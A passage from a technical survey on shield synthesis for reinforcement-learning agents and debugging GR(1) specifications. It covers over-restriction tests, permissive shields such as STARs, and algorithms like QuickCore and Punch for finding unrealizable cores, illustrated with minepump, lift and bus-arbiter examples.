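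The test does not show how to resolve the conflict. *Debugging Formal Specifications with Simplified Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, 2009) argues that a tool cannot choose the fix, because several are usually possible and only the designer knows how the system should behave. In the corridor, the designer could install a door that stays open longer, use a robot that can reverse, or accept that the crossing is too dangerous.

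Beyond this single test, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) proposes running a series of automatic checks, overnight if necessary. Unexpected results point to wrong or missing parts of the specification. The paper argues that if a specification is compact enough for synthesis, a series of similarly difficult checks is usually feasible too.

### High water that must clear again and again

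In the minepump, the desired progress is that high water always clears eventually. Georgescu and colleagues express this with an additional output, highwater_flag, and two guarantees:

```
G(highwater → highwater_flag)
GF(¬highwater_flag)
```

Since the flag must be on whenever the water is high, the second guarantee prevents the water from staying high forever.

The extended specification is realizable with both original assumptions in place. High water lasts at most three steps, because the pump can run after the first two and clear the water by the fourth.

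This changes if high water and methane can occur together. The designer then has to drop the no-overlap assumption and weaken the high-water guarantee, so that the pump must run only after high water without methane:

```
G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)
```

The safety requirements alone are still realizable, since the pump can stay off after methane appears. Adding the progress guarantee makes the specification unrealizable, because constant methane can keep the pump off while the water stays high. Without the test, the designer could deploy a shield that prevents explosions but leaves the mine flooded.

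It is not enough to assume that methane is absent infinitely often. If methane is present in every second step, the pump can never run for two steps in a row, and the drainage assumption never applies. The pump needs a methane-free window of two steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | absent | absent | present or absent | present or absent |
| Pump | on or off | on | on | on or off |
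| High water | yes | yes | yes | no |

Georgescu and colleagues therefore add the assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which makes the specification realizable. If the robot can reverse, it needs an assumption of the same form, with an open door in place of absent methane.

The assumption is reasonable in their simulation. Once methane has cleared, it has a one-in-six chance of returning at each step, so five out of six methane-free periods last at least two steps. For a real mine, the assumption would need separate evidence. Monitoring could never refute it, since it is a liveness requirement, but Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the monitor warn when no window has occurred for a long time.

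### Measuring over-restriction

The **override rate** is the share of steps in which the shield replaces the agent's action. It doesn't show whether the shield is at fault. The following results come from the minepump simulation after the no-overlap assumption failed. Success means the agent satisfied both the methane guarantee and the weakened high-water guarantee.

| Shield | Override rate | Success rate | Average reward |
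|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | −672 |
| Enforces only the methane guarantee | 1% | 0% | −669 |
| Enforces only the high-water guarantee | 40% | 0% | −814 |
| Enforces both, but passes actions through in a deadlock | 40% | 0% | −747 |
| Repairs its specification at run time | 19% | 100% | −765 |

The shield with the lowest override rate interfered little because it did not enforce the high-water guarantee. The only shield that achieved full compliance intervened in about a fifth of all steps. The override rate can also be low when the shield confines the agent. If the corridor robot learns to stop trying to enter cell 3, the rate falls to zero, but the robot still never reaches its goal. With a pre-shield the rate is always zero, because the agent chooses only among permitted actions.

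**Task completion** measures what the designer ultimately cares about, as long as it is measured separately from safety. Georgescu and colleagues also tested their method on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Their success rate for this game covers only the oxygen rule. In training, the shielded agents and two learning methods that encourage safety without a shield all had a success rate of 100%, but the shielded agents had average rewards between 224 and 377, compared with only about 20 for the other two methods. The agent with the highest reward used a simple shield that considered the oxygen level but not the depth, so a coarser model does not always reduce performance.

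A strict shield can still let the agent complete its task. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The agent quickly learned to do so, even though its shield had a risk threshold of zero and assumed the worst about the adversary. However, task completion also depends on the agent's skill and the test environments. An agent can fail under a good shield because it has learned badly, or succeed under an over-restrictive one because the door happened to stay open.

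A graph search can check goal reachability without training an agent. It determines whether any sequence of permitted actions leads from the start to the goal. This detects shields that confine the agent to a region without the goal, but misses those that let it move forever without reaching the goal, because the path found may depend on the environment cooperating.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, apply a related check to synthesized robot controllers, searching each one for deadlocks and for states from which it can no longer reach the goal. They found such traps even though the specifications were realizable and included liveness requirements. A controller can satisfy such a specification without reaching its goal if it makes an environment assumption fail. In six comparisons, only one tested formulation consistently produced controllers that passed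 the check and could run.

Reachability also doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach its target. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields under which the agent reaches its target with probability one, but with no upper bound on the number of steps. If the corridor door were open at random in one step out of ten, the robot that can reverse would need 111 steps on average to get from cell 2 to cell 5, compared with seven if the door were open half the time.

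## Shields that keep goals reachable or enforce them

A specification with an added liveness guarantee generally has no most permissive shield, even when it is realizable. Designers therefore have to choose between a shield that permits everything that keeps the goal reachable, under which the agent may never reach it, and a shield that enforces the goal but blocks some correct behaviour.

### Why waiting has no last permitted step

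A safety requirement has a single most permissive shield, which blocks exactly the moves that leave the winning region. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) show that this remains true when safety depends on several past states. They limit the speed and acceleration of a car on a road divided into cells. An acceleration limit depends on three consecutive positions, so the shield has to remember the last two, and with that memory the problem becomes an ordinary safety game.

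A shield cannot always enforce a liveness requirement while permitting every strategy that satisfies it. In the smaller mine, the pump must be off in the step after methane is present and must run infinitely often. Suppose there is no methane for now. For every number n, the system can win by repeatedly leaving the pump off for n steps and then running it for one. A shield that permits all of these strategies can never force the pump to run at the current step, because some winning strategy leaves it off for one more step, so the shield also permits an agent that never runs the pump.

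Heck and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. If a shield allows a set of policies, it also allows any policy if each of its finite histories is consistent with one of them. For every n, the policy that never pumps is consistent with the n-step strategy for the first n steps, so a shield that allows all the n-step strategies also allows never pumping. This mixing is harmless for safety because a violation would appear in a finite history, and no winning strategy permits such a history.

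A learning agent can have a reason to exploit the gap. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a player must visit a certain state infinitely often but loses some reward at each visit. If the player never waits more than m steps between visits, its average reward is at most m/(m + 1), so it can always do better by waiting longer. Only a strategy whose waits grow without limit reaches an average of 1.

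Several researchers have settled for less than full permissiveness. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz show that in parity games, which can express every LTL requirement, some winning strategy always permits everything that the memoryless winning strategies do. Memoryless strategies choose each move from the current state alone. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) discusses covering all winning strategies up to a chosen memory size. Bouyer and colleagues instead assign a penalty to every blocked move, minimize the long-run average penalty, and prove that an optimal strategy exists.

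### The GR(1) winning region as a shield

Georgescu and colleagues keep the permissiveness and give up enforcement. Their shield permits every action that keeps the game in the winning region W of the full GR(1) specification, justice conditions included. A labelling function L_S translates the state s of the agent's environment into input values, and L_A translates an action a into output values. In game state ν, the permitted set is:

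```
A(s, ν) = { a | ρₛ allows the step from ν to ν′, and ν′ ∈ W }
          where ν′ = (L_S(s), L_A(a))
```

The condition that ν′ lies in W comes from their proofs. Their printed transition rule, (W ∧ ρₑ) → ρₛ, only requires the step to be legal, so under that rule the shield could let the agent move legally to a state from which the goal is unreachable.

With the condition in place, the permitted set is never empty as long as the environment keeps to its assumptions. As with a safety shield, this is because the game starts in W, and from there the system can answer every legal input with a move that stays in W. However, the shield could deadlock even inside W if the agent has no action that produces the required combination of outputs.

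This argument relies only on the assumptions about the initial state and single steps. If a justice assumption fails, the shield can still permit an action, but the goal may be unattainable.

How much the GR(1) shield adds to a safety shield depends on whether the agent can make irreversible mistakes. Suppose the smaller mine has a lock that the agent can close but never reopen, and the pump cannot run while the lock is closed. Closing it breaks no safety rule, so a safety shield permits it. The GR(1) shield blocks it because the pump could never run again. Without the lock, and assuming that methane is absent infinitely often, all four states of the smaller mine are winning, so the GR(1) shield permits exactly what a safety shield permits, including leaving the pump off forever.

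Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their shield keeps the goals achievable from every state the agent visits but does not enforce them. For this reason, they judge success in Seaquest only by the oxygen rule, not by whether the submarine reaches the divers. The shield may be enough for an agent whose reward favours the goal, but if the reward favours staying away from the goal, the agent can learn to do that without the shield ever intervening.

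### Strategy templates

The GR(1) shield lets every winning strategy through, since none of them leaves W, but it lets losing ones through as well. Strategy templates err in the other direction. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe an infinite set of winning strategies by means of local conditions on the system's moves, or edges:

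- **Unsafe edges:** the system never takes them.
- **Co-live edges:** the system takes them only finitely often.
- **Live groups:** if the game visits the starting states of a group of edges infinitely often, the system takes some edge of that group infinitely often.

The unsafe edges are the moves out of the winning region. For a goal that must recur, the algorithm builds the live groups outwards from the goal, much like the Y layers in GR(1) synthesis. It collects the states from which the game reaches the goal whatever either player does. Then it finds the states from which the system can move into this set, makes those moves a live group, and repeats the procedure with the enlarged set. A system that keeps using every group moves closer layer by layer, so it reaches the goal again and again. Co-live edges are needed when something must eventually stop, such as when a robot must leave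 a zone for good.

Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than solving the game. Every strategy that follows the template wins, but some winning strategies do not follow it. Suppose a robot must reach d infinitely often and can go there from a either directly or through b, where the environment sends it on to d or back to a. The robot wins if it tries b first and goes directly only after being sent back. But if the environment always sends it on to d, the robot never takes the direct edge, which the template requires it to take infinitely often.

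In these games, the players take turns. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends the idea to games in which both players move at once. In such games, the system can ensure progress only by choosing at random, giving a positive probability to every action that might turn out to be the right one.

### Raising the probability of progress

A template constrains infinite behaviour, but a shield has to act at each step. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses counters to apply the template step by step. Its shields, called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), act on an agent that has already learned a policy. The policy must give every available action a nonzero probability. The shield needs information about which transitions are possible, but not about their probabilities or rewards.

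For each co-live action, the shield counts how often the agent has taken it. For each live group, it counts the visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group. If μ(a) is the policy's probability for action a, the shield computes a weight w(a):

```
a is unsafe:             w(a) = 0
a is co-live:            w(a) = μ(a) − γ · count(a)
a is in live group H:    w(a) = μ(a) + γ · count(H)
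otherwise:               w(a) = μ(a)
```

The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. Then it removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the shield pushes the agent towards the goal. An operator can change both θ and γ while the agent is running.

Suppose a robot in a hall works with probability 60%, docks at its charger with probability 20% and enters a stairwell with probability 20%. The stairwell is unsafe, and docking is the only action in a live group. Let θ and γ both be 0.2. On the first visit, the shield removes the stairwell and rescales the other two actions to 75% for working and 25% for docking. If the robot works, the weight of docking is 0.4 on the next visit, and its probability is 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 40%.

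The table gives the probability that the robot docks on its next visit to the hall. In the last column, working is a co-live action.

| Earlier visits without docking | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.2, working co-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 57% | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | 70% | 100% | – |
| 11 | 100% | – | – |

With γ = 0.2, the robot has to dock by the twelfth visit, because the probability of working has fallen to the threshold by then. Only about one robot in 80,000 would get that far without docking. The average robot docks after 2.6 visits, compared with 4 if the shield only blocked the stairwell. The threshold makes docking certain rather than nearly certain, because without it the probability of working would shrink on every visit but never reach zero.

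The live group's counter returns to zero when the robot docks, and the robot can then work again. The counter of a co-live action never resets, so in the last column the robot can work in the hall only three times.

### How much the shield interferes

Anand and colleagues prove that a policy shielded in this way always follows its template. An agent that starts in the winning region therefore satisfies the objective for every positive γ, provided the model has the right transitions. It does so in every run if the designer treated chance events as an adversary when computing the template, and with probability one if the designer treated them as random. The shield removes a co-live action after at most about 1/γ uses. They also show that, for templates made up only of live groups, a counter cannot exceed the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1)/γ. With the parameters of the first column, this bound would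 be 20.

They also prove that the shield can interfere arbitrarily little. For any ε above zero, there are values of γ and θ with the following effects, though some of the results need further conditions:

| Effect of the shield | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| No history of a given length becomes less likely by ε or more, if it can still lead to the objective | None |
| The long-run average change in action probabilities, weighted by a cost that the designer chooses, is below ε | The template has no unsafe or co-live actions |
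| The discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, falls by less than ε | Every state is winning |
| The average reward falls by less than ε | Every state is winning and reachable from every other, and the objective is to visit one set of states infinitely often |

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but the parameters can be impractically small. The bound behind the second row contains the term γ/(1 − m)², where m is the highest probability, below 1, with which the original policy misses a live group that it could take. For a policy that docks only 1% of the time, 1/(1 − m)² is 10,000. The bound is loose because the shield itself makes docking more likely, but an agent that strongly prefers to avoid the goal still needs a tiny γ to keep its behaviour nearly unchanged, and it may then take very long to reach the goal.

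If every state is reachable from every other, as the conditions for the average reward require, a policy that gives every action a positive probability visits the goal infinitely often with probability one, even without a shield. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that such visits can be extremely rare. In these settings, the shield's practical benefit is that the agent reaches the goal more often, which their main experiment measures.

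### The FactoryBot experiment

FactoryBot is a simulated robot on a square grid with random walls and sides of 5 to 13 cells. The robot first learned only to maximize its average reward, and was later required to visit a separate goal region infinitely often. Anand and colleagues generated 383 grids. In 189 of them, called Far, the rewards were 70% to 90% of the grid's side length away from the goal region. In the other 194, called Close, the distance was 10% to 20%.

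The experiments compared STARs with a naive method that only makes the robot's policy more random. Each robot ran for 100,000 steps from a random starting position. When average rewards were equally close to the maximum, the robots with STARs visited the goal region much more often. Visits stayed very rare with the naive method because the extra randomness made the robot wander over the whole grid. With STARs, a higher γ led to more visits and less reward. The trade-off was steeper on the Far grids, where each visit kept the robot away from its rewards for longer.

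The experiment supports the claim that γ works as an adjustable control. It is weaker evidence that STARs are better than other shields, since the naive method is easy to beat. Anand and colleagues could not run the two closest existing methods because the tools were not accessible. They also applied STARs to a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, and showed the effect with recordings instead of success rates.

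### When no strategy meets every objective

Both methods start from a winning region, so neither can enforce an unrealizable combined objective. GR(1) synthesis reports that the specification is unrealizable and produces no shield. If the winning region is empty, the template algorithm still returns a template, but one with no unsafe edges, co-live edges or live groups. A shield built from this template would hardly change the agent's behaviour, so the designer has to check that the winning region is not empty before deploying the shield.

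In both cases, an impossible goal also leaves the agent without protection it could have had if the goal were dropped. In the smaller mine, the winning region of the full specification is empty if the designer makes no assumption about methane, even though the rule against pumping after methane is easy to enforce by itself. A designer can preserve this protection by computing the winning region for the safety requirements separately and keeping the resulting shield as a fallback.

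Objectives can also conflict when they arrive one at a time. Suppose a robot in a west hall must return to a depot there infinitely often, and an operator later requires it to visit a charger in the east hall infinitely often. The only door lets the robot go east but not back. From the west hall, the robot can meet either objective alone, but not both.

STARs handle a new objective by composing templates. The algorithm solves the game for the new objective alone, keeps the states that are winning for both objectives, and merges the two templates. It then looks for conflicts, such as a state where every edge of a live group is forbidden. Here, the charger's template requires the robot to use the door, which the depot's template forbids. To resolve this, the algorithm requires the robot to eventually stay away from the conflicting states, and solves the games again. In the two halls, this leaves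 no winning state.

Composition can miss solutions that exist, because each template leaves out some winning strategies, but this seems to be rare in practice. Anand and colleagues (2023) tested composition on 1,400 benchmark games, and it found the full winning region every time. When all objectives were available from the start, it was also faster than a leading complete solver in more than 90% of cases. GR(1) synthesis always finds the full winning region for any number of justice guarantees, but it has to solve the whole game again each time one is added.

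The guarantees of STARs carry over to new objectives only if the agent is in the combined winning region at the moment of the update. If it is not, the operator can reject the new objective, and the old shield can still enforce the old ones. Anand and colleagues argue that robots are seldom outside this region, because most can retrace their steps, and a new liveness objective then never shrinks the winning region. They added only objectives of this kind during the FactoryBot runs, so the experiment does not test what happens when the region shrinks.

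In Seaquest, goals can become unreachable because a submarine cannot replenish its oxygen until it surfaces. When Georgescu and colleagues made the oxygen run out faster than the specification assumed, the winning region shrank, and the submarine could no longer reach divers at some depths without risking its oxygen supply. No shield could keep all the goals reachable, so the specification had to change.

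## Finding the conflicting requirements: unrealizable cores

A failed realizability check shows that a specification has to change, but doesn't identify which guarantees conflict. Often only a handful out of dozens do. An unrealizable core is a group of guarantees that are unrealizable together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest realizable. Cores also help when a specification fails the test for over-restriction, because every core then contains the added progress guarantee and requirements that block it.

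Algorithms for finding cores rely on the monotonicity of unrealizability in the guarantees, meaning that adding a guarantee to an unrealizable specification never makes it realizable. An extra guarantee restricts the system but not the environment, so an environment strategy that defeated every system before still does. Equivalently, removing guarantees from a realizable specification keeps it realizable, because the same system satisfies those that remain.

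An algorithm can therefore try removing each guarantee once, without rechecking the ones it keeps. If removing a guarantee g would make the current set realizable, the algorithm keeps g. Later removals only shrink the set, so the set without g stays realizable and g is still necessary.

Removing an assumption gives the environment more freedom, so an unrealizable specification stays unrealizable, and an algorithm that minimized assumptions in the same way as guarantees would discard them all. Cimatti, Roveri, Schuppan and Tchaltsev, who proposed cores as a debugging aid in *Diagnostic Information for Realizability* (2008), minimized the guarantees first and then removed an assumption only if every remaining guarantee stayed necessary for the conflict. Könighofer keeps all assumptions, partly because this second stage takes a lot of computation. Removing an assumption could also make the explanation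 of the conflict depend on environment behaviour that the designer had ruled out.

### Shrinking the set of guarantees

The running example of Maoz and Shalom, in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, is a three-floor variant of the lift controller from *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. As in the original, a button that is on stays on until the lift is at its floor, and goes off in the next step. The system has nine guarantees:

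| Name | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Start | The lift starts at floor 1 |
| Step | The lift moves at most one floor per step |
| No-up | The lift moves up only if some button is on |
| Answer 1, Answer 2, Answer 3 | GF(button j is on → lift at floor j) |
| Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3 | GF(lift at floor j) |

**Linear minimization** goes through the guarantees one at a time and removes each one if the rest are still unrealizable. It needs one realizability check per guarantee, so nine for the lift. Going down the list, it removes Start, Step, the three Answer guarantees and Visit 1, which leaves the core No-up, Visit 2 and Visit 3. Going up the list, it ends with Start, No-up and Visit 2. The result depends on the order because a specification can have several cores. Each core is only a local minimum, meaning that none of its proper subsets is unrealizable but another core may be smaller.

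**Delta debugging**, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed to shrink inputs that make a program fail, tries to remove large groups at once. It splits the set into two halves and checks each. If one half is unrealizable, the algorithm continues with that half alone. If neither is, it splits the set into smaller parts, and checks each part and then everything except that part. By monotonicity, it can skip any set that lies inside one it already knows to be realizable. For the lift, it makes these checks:

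| Check | Guarantees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, Step, No-up, Answer 1 | Realizable |
| 2 | Answer 2, Answer 3, Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3 | Realizable |
| 3 | All except Start and Step | Unrealizable: remove Start and Step |
| 4 | No-up, Answer 1, Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3 | Unrealizable: remove Answer 2 and Answer 3 |
| 5 | Answer 1, Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3 | Realizable |
| 6 | No-up, Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3 | Unrealizable: remove Answer 1 |
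| 7 | No-up, Visit 2, Visit 3 | Unrealizable: remove Visit 1 |
| 8 | No-up, Visit 3 | Realizable |
| 9 | No-up, Visit 2 | Realizable: the set from check 7 is a core |

Delta debugging's nine checks are no improvement over linear minimization here. It saves checks when the core is small and the specification is large, because each successful check can then discard many guarantees. The number of checks grows logarithmically with the number of guarantees in the best case and quadratically in the worst case.

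Könighofer and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 30 faulty variants of two hardware specifications, with 90 to 6,004 properties each. Delta debugging was 157 times faster in total. For one variant of a bus arbiter, it took 8 seconds, while linear minimization took almost five hours. But for one variant of a data buffer, delta debugging was about five times slower. That variant had the largest core they measured, with 49 elements, and attempts to remove large groups of elements fail more often when much of the set is necessary.

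**QuickXplain** also splits the set in half, but minimizes the halves in turn. It shrinks one half while keeping the other complete, and then shrinks the other half while keeping what is left of the first. Each half is minimized recursively in the same way. With n guarantees and a largest core of size k, the number of checks is at most of the order of

```
k + k · log(n/k)
```

This bound is much better than the quadratic one for delta debugging, but delta debugging was faster in Maoz and Shalom's tests. It was about ten times faster on the easiest specifications, and the two took almost the same time on the slowest ones.

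### QuickCore: justice conditions first

These three algorithms treat a realizability check as a black box, and would work equally well for any other monotonic property. Maoz and Shalom designed QuickCore specifically for GR(1), where some checks cost far less than others. It minimizes the guarantees by type, in the order that makes the later checks cheapest:

1. **Justice guarantees.** QuickCore first removes all of them and checks whether the specification is still unrealizable. If it is, the core needs none, and QuickCore drops the justice assumptions too. Otherwise, it uses delta debugging to find a minimal set of justice guarantees, while keeping all the others.
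2. **Safety guarantees.** It minimizes these with delta debugging, keeping the justice guarantees it has found and all initial conditions.
3. **Initial conditions.** It computes the winning region once and then tries to remove each initial condition in turn.

Justice conditions come first because they cause the nested fixpoints, so having fewer of them makes every later check faster. Dropping the justice assumptions in the first stage is safe because, when no justice guarantees are left, the system wins every infinite play with or without those assumptions.

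QuickCore handles initial conditions last because they matter only in the final check of whether the system can start inside the winning region. Once QuickCore has the region, this check takes a few symbolic operations per condition, but the region has to be exact. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (Firman, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) describes ways to speed up realizability checks, and Spectra's implementation of QuickCore uses them. One shortcut stops the computation as soon as the remaining region is too small for the system to win. QuickCore has to turn this shortcut off before the last stage because the unfinished region is larger than the true winning region and could make an unnecessary initial condition look necessary.

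The lift specification is realizable without its six justice guarantees, because the lift can stay at floor 1 forever. QuickCore therefore searches for a minimal set of justice guarantees and finds Visit 2. The second stage leaves No-up, and the third leaves Start.

### Punch: all six cores of the lift

If a designer resolves one core, the specification may still be unrealizable because of another. Maoz and Shalom developed Punch to find all cores. It starts with a single core C, computed by QuickCore or delta debugging. For each guarantee g in C, it checks whether the full specification is still unrealizable without g. If it is realizable, g belongs to every core. Otherwise, some other core does not contain g, so Punch searches the specification without g in the same way.

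Punch finds every core. Suppose D is a core other than C. D cannot contain all of C, because C is unrealizable and D would then not be minimal. So C has some guarantee that D lacks, and when Punch removes that guarantee, the remaining guarantees still include all of D, so Punch can still find it.

For the lift, Punch starts with Start, No-up and Visit 2. Removing No-up makes the specification realizable, while removing either of the other two does not. After these three checks, it is clear that there are more cores and that No-up is the only guarantee they all share. The full search finds six:

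| Core | How the environment wins |
|---|---|
| Start, No-up, Visit 2 | It leaves all buttons off, so the lift can never leave floor 1 |
| Start, No-up, Visit 3 | The same |
| Visit 1, No-up, Visit 2 | It leaves all buttons off, and once the lift has visited floor 1, it cannot go back up to floor 2 |
| Visit 1, No-up, Visit 3 | The same, for floor 3 |
| Visit 2, No-up, Visit 3 | It leaves all buttons off, and once the lift has visited floor 2, it cannot go back up to floor 3 |
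| Step, No-up, Answer 1, Visit 3 | It switches on button 1 once, and the lift gets stuck below floor 3 |

In the last core, Start is needed because the lift could otherwise begin at floor 3 and stay there. When button 1 goes on, Answer 1 eventually brings the lift down to floor 1. The button is still on when the lift arrives, so the lift may move up in the next step, but Step allows it to go only as far as floor 2. By then the button is off, and if the environment leaves all buttons off, No-up keeps the lift from ever reaching floor 3. Without Step, the lift could jump straight from floor 1 to floor 3.

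Every core contains No-up because the other eight guarantees are compatible. A lift that starts at floor 1 and travels up and down forever, one floor at a time, visits every floor and answers every call. All the conflicts arise because No-up lets the environment decide when the lift may rise.

The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of guarantees, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case. Finding the guarantees shared by all cores takes much less computation, because it only requires finding one core and then running one check for each of its members.

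### Conflicts that involve auxiliary variables

Specification languages offer constructs that plain GR(1) lacks, such as "yesterday", which appears in the minepump's drainage assumption. Spectra translates such constructs into GR(1) by adding auxiliary variables and rules that determine their values. It treats the variables as outputs and the rules as guarantees.

A core algorithm gives wrong results if it minimizes only the guarantees that the designer wrote and always keeps the auxiliary rules. Maoz and Shalom show this with an output b and a monitor a, which is an auxiliary variable that keeps track of something during a run:

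```
Monitor rule 1:   a is false in the first step
Monitor rule 2:   G(a → X a)
Guarantee 1:      b is true in the first step
Guarantee 2:      G(b ↔ a)
```

The faulty method returns the two guarantees as the core, but they are realizable by themselves because the system can keep a and b true from the start. The conflict also depends on monitor rule 1, so the correct core has three members. If auxiliary rules alone cause the conflict, the faulty method can return an empty core, which doesn't help the designer find the mistake.

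Maoz and Shalom give each construct in the original specification an identifier that covers everything the translation produced from it. When the algorithm removes a "yesterday" formula, it also removes the matching variable and rules. Minimizing every translated rule separately would give the designer fragments of an internal translation. The lines inside a monitor have separate identifiers because the designer wrote each of them and any one could be wrong.

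### Results on student and synthetic specifications

Maoz and Shalom evaluated their algorithms on two sets of specifications. The first set was all 40 unrealizable GR(1) specifications in the SYNTECH benchmarks, 14 from 2015 and 26 from 2017. SYNTECH contains 227 specifications that third-year computer science students wrote for ten Lego robots in a project class. The second set was 30 synthetic specifications, which were made by introducing three types of error into a bus arbiter and a data buffer, each in five sizes.

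In the student specifications, a typical core had about 5 guarantees out of 25. All three algorithms for finding a single core returned cores of similar size. Searching for the smallest core gained little. QuickCore's cores averaged 5.1 guarantees for the 2015 specifications and 4.5 for the 2017 ones, while the smallest cores that Punch found averaged 5.1 and 3.9.

Finding more than one core matters more, since 28 of the 40 student specifications had several. Nine had at least ten cores, and four had at least 100. These counts are minimums because Punch did not always finish. On average, the guarantees common to all cores made up 77% of the smallest core for the 2015 specifications and 53% for the 2017 ones.

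The next table shows QuickCore's running time as a percentage of delta debugging's, grouped by how long delta debugging took:

| Time for delta debugging | Student, 2015 | Student, 2017 | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 s | 79% | 138% | 153% |
| 0.1–1 s | 51% | 37% | 63% |
| 1–10 s | – | 54% | 71% |
| 10–100 s | – | 6% | 30% |
| Over 100 s | – | 1.5% | 20% |

QuickCore was slower only where both algorithms finished almost instantly. It reduced the number of realizability checks by a median of only 11% to 20%, so most of the speed-up on hard specifications must come from making each check faster.

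Listing all cores took much longer. With a limit of ten minutes, Punch finished for all 14 specifications from 2015 and for 22 of the 26 from 2017. A simple top-down search finished for fewer than half. On the synthetic specifications, the top-down search never finished, and Punch finished for only 6 of 30, even when it used QuickCore to find single cores. For large specifications, a designer may have to work with only a few cores and the guarantees they share.

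Maoz and Shalom measured size and speed, but did not test whether engineers debug specifications better with a core than without one. They also leave open whether a tool should present all of 100 cores, and in which order. The students had never written LTL specifications before, so their mistakes may differ from those of professionals. None of the 70 specifications describes a shield for a learning agent. The evaluation also did not compare Punch with MUST, a leading general tool for listing all minimal conflicts.

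Maoz and Shalom used a program to check that every core in their logs was minimal, but *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) reports that Spectra's implementation of Punch could return non-minimal sets in its experiments. A non-minimal set still contains a real conflict, but it may lead a designer to change a guarantee that has no part in that conflict. Rechecking realizability after each change catches this mistake.

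### From cores to candidate repairs

If a designer leaves every guarantee in a core unchanged, the specification stays unrealizable no matter how the other guarantees change. A repair that only weakens guarantees must therefore change at least one guarantee in every core. A hitting set is a set of guarantees that shares at least one member with every core, and it is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. Removing all the guarantees in a hitting set makes the specification realizable, because the remaining guarantees contain no core.

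Könighofer and colleagues adapt model-based diagnosis to unrealizable specifications. Engineers normally use this method to locate faulty components when a physical system's observed behaviour contradicts the description of how it should work. Here the conflict is within the specification itself, and the guarantees take the place of the components. Each diagnosis is a minimal hitting set of the cores, which is a minimal group of guarantees that the designer could change together to repair the specification.

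The six cores of the lift have five minimal hitting sets:

| Guarantees to remove | What the lift can then do |
|---|---|
| No-up | Travel up and down forever, even when nobody calls it |
| Visit 2, Visit 3 | Wait at floor 1 and answer every call |
| Start, Visit 1, Visit 3 | Wait at floor 2 and answer every call |
| Start, Visit 1, Visit 2, Step | Wait at floor 3 and answer every call, jumping from floor 1 to floor 3 |
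| Start, Visit 1, Visit 2, Answer 1 | Wait at floor 3 and ignore calls from floor 1 |

The best repair may remove more guarantees than the smallest one. Removing No-up drops only one guarantee, but the empty lift then has to keep moving. Removing Visit 2 and Visit 3 drops two and results in an ordinary lift. Diagnosis narrows the choice to five candidates, and the designer has to decide between them.

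Könighofer and colleagues compute the hitting sets with an algorithm by Reiter that starts with the smallest ones and looks for further cores only when needed. If it runs out of time, it misses only the larger sets, which are generally less likely to point to the mistake.

A diagnosis with a single member is a guarantee that belongs to every core, so it is one of the shared guarantees that Punch identifies. In the 30 hardware variants, Könighofer and colleagues found 37% fewer single-member diagnoses than core members. A designer trying to fix the specification with one change would thus have failed with more than a third of the elements in a core. Finding the diagnoses took 4.7 times as long as finding one core.

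A bus arbiter with two masters, the components that compete for the bus, shows how such a dead end arises. In this example from Könighofer and colleagues, the designer adds a requirement that the output DECIDE stay off as long as a certain input keeps changing. The arbiter can change its grants only while DECIDE is on, so by continuing to change that input, the environment can let one master keep the bus while both request it forever. The core has seven guarantees, including the rule that the grant to master 1 changes only while DECIDE is on. Removing that rule resolves this core, but the specification stays unrealizable because the same conflict exists for the grant to master 0.

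Apart from the new requirement, the core contains only two guarantees whose removal alone would make the specification realizable. One is that master 1 must not wait forever. The other keeps two outputs, A0 and A1, off under certain conditions, and seems unrelated to the problem. It is in the core only because without it the arbiter could satisfy the specification by forcing the environment to violate an assumption instead of by sharing the bus. Diagnosis does not distinguish removing this guarantee from a genuine repair.

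Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel use cores and hitting sets as a baseline for automatic repair when the environment breaks an assumption. The baseline drops the broken assumption, computes the cores with Punch, and removes the guarantees in one minimal hitting set. For the minepump without its no-overlap assumption, it removes either the high-water guarantee, which results in a controller that never runs the pump, or the methane guarantee, which results in one that always runs it. Weakening the high-water guarantee to apply only when there is no methane would give up less than removing it. A hitting set shows which guarantees to change, but weakening them is often better than removing them.

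### Removing outputs as well as guarantees

Several guarantees may together restrict an output too much, even if none of them is wrong by itself. Könighofer and colleagues therefore let the core algorithm remove outputs as well as guarantees. To remove an output o, they replace each guarantee g with ∃o. g, so that no guarantee restricts o any more. A trace satisfies ∃o. g if some choice of values for o would make g true.

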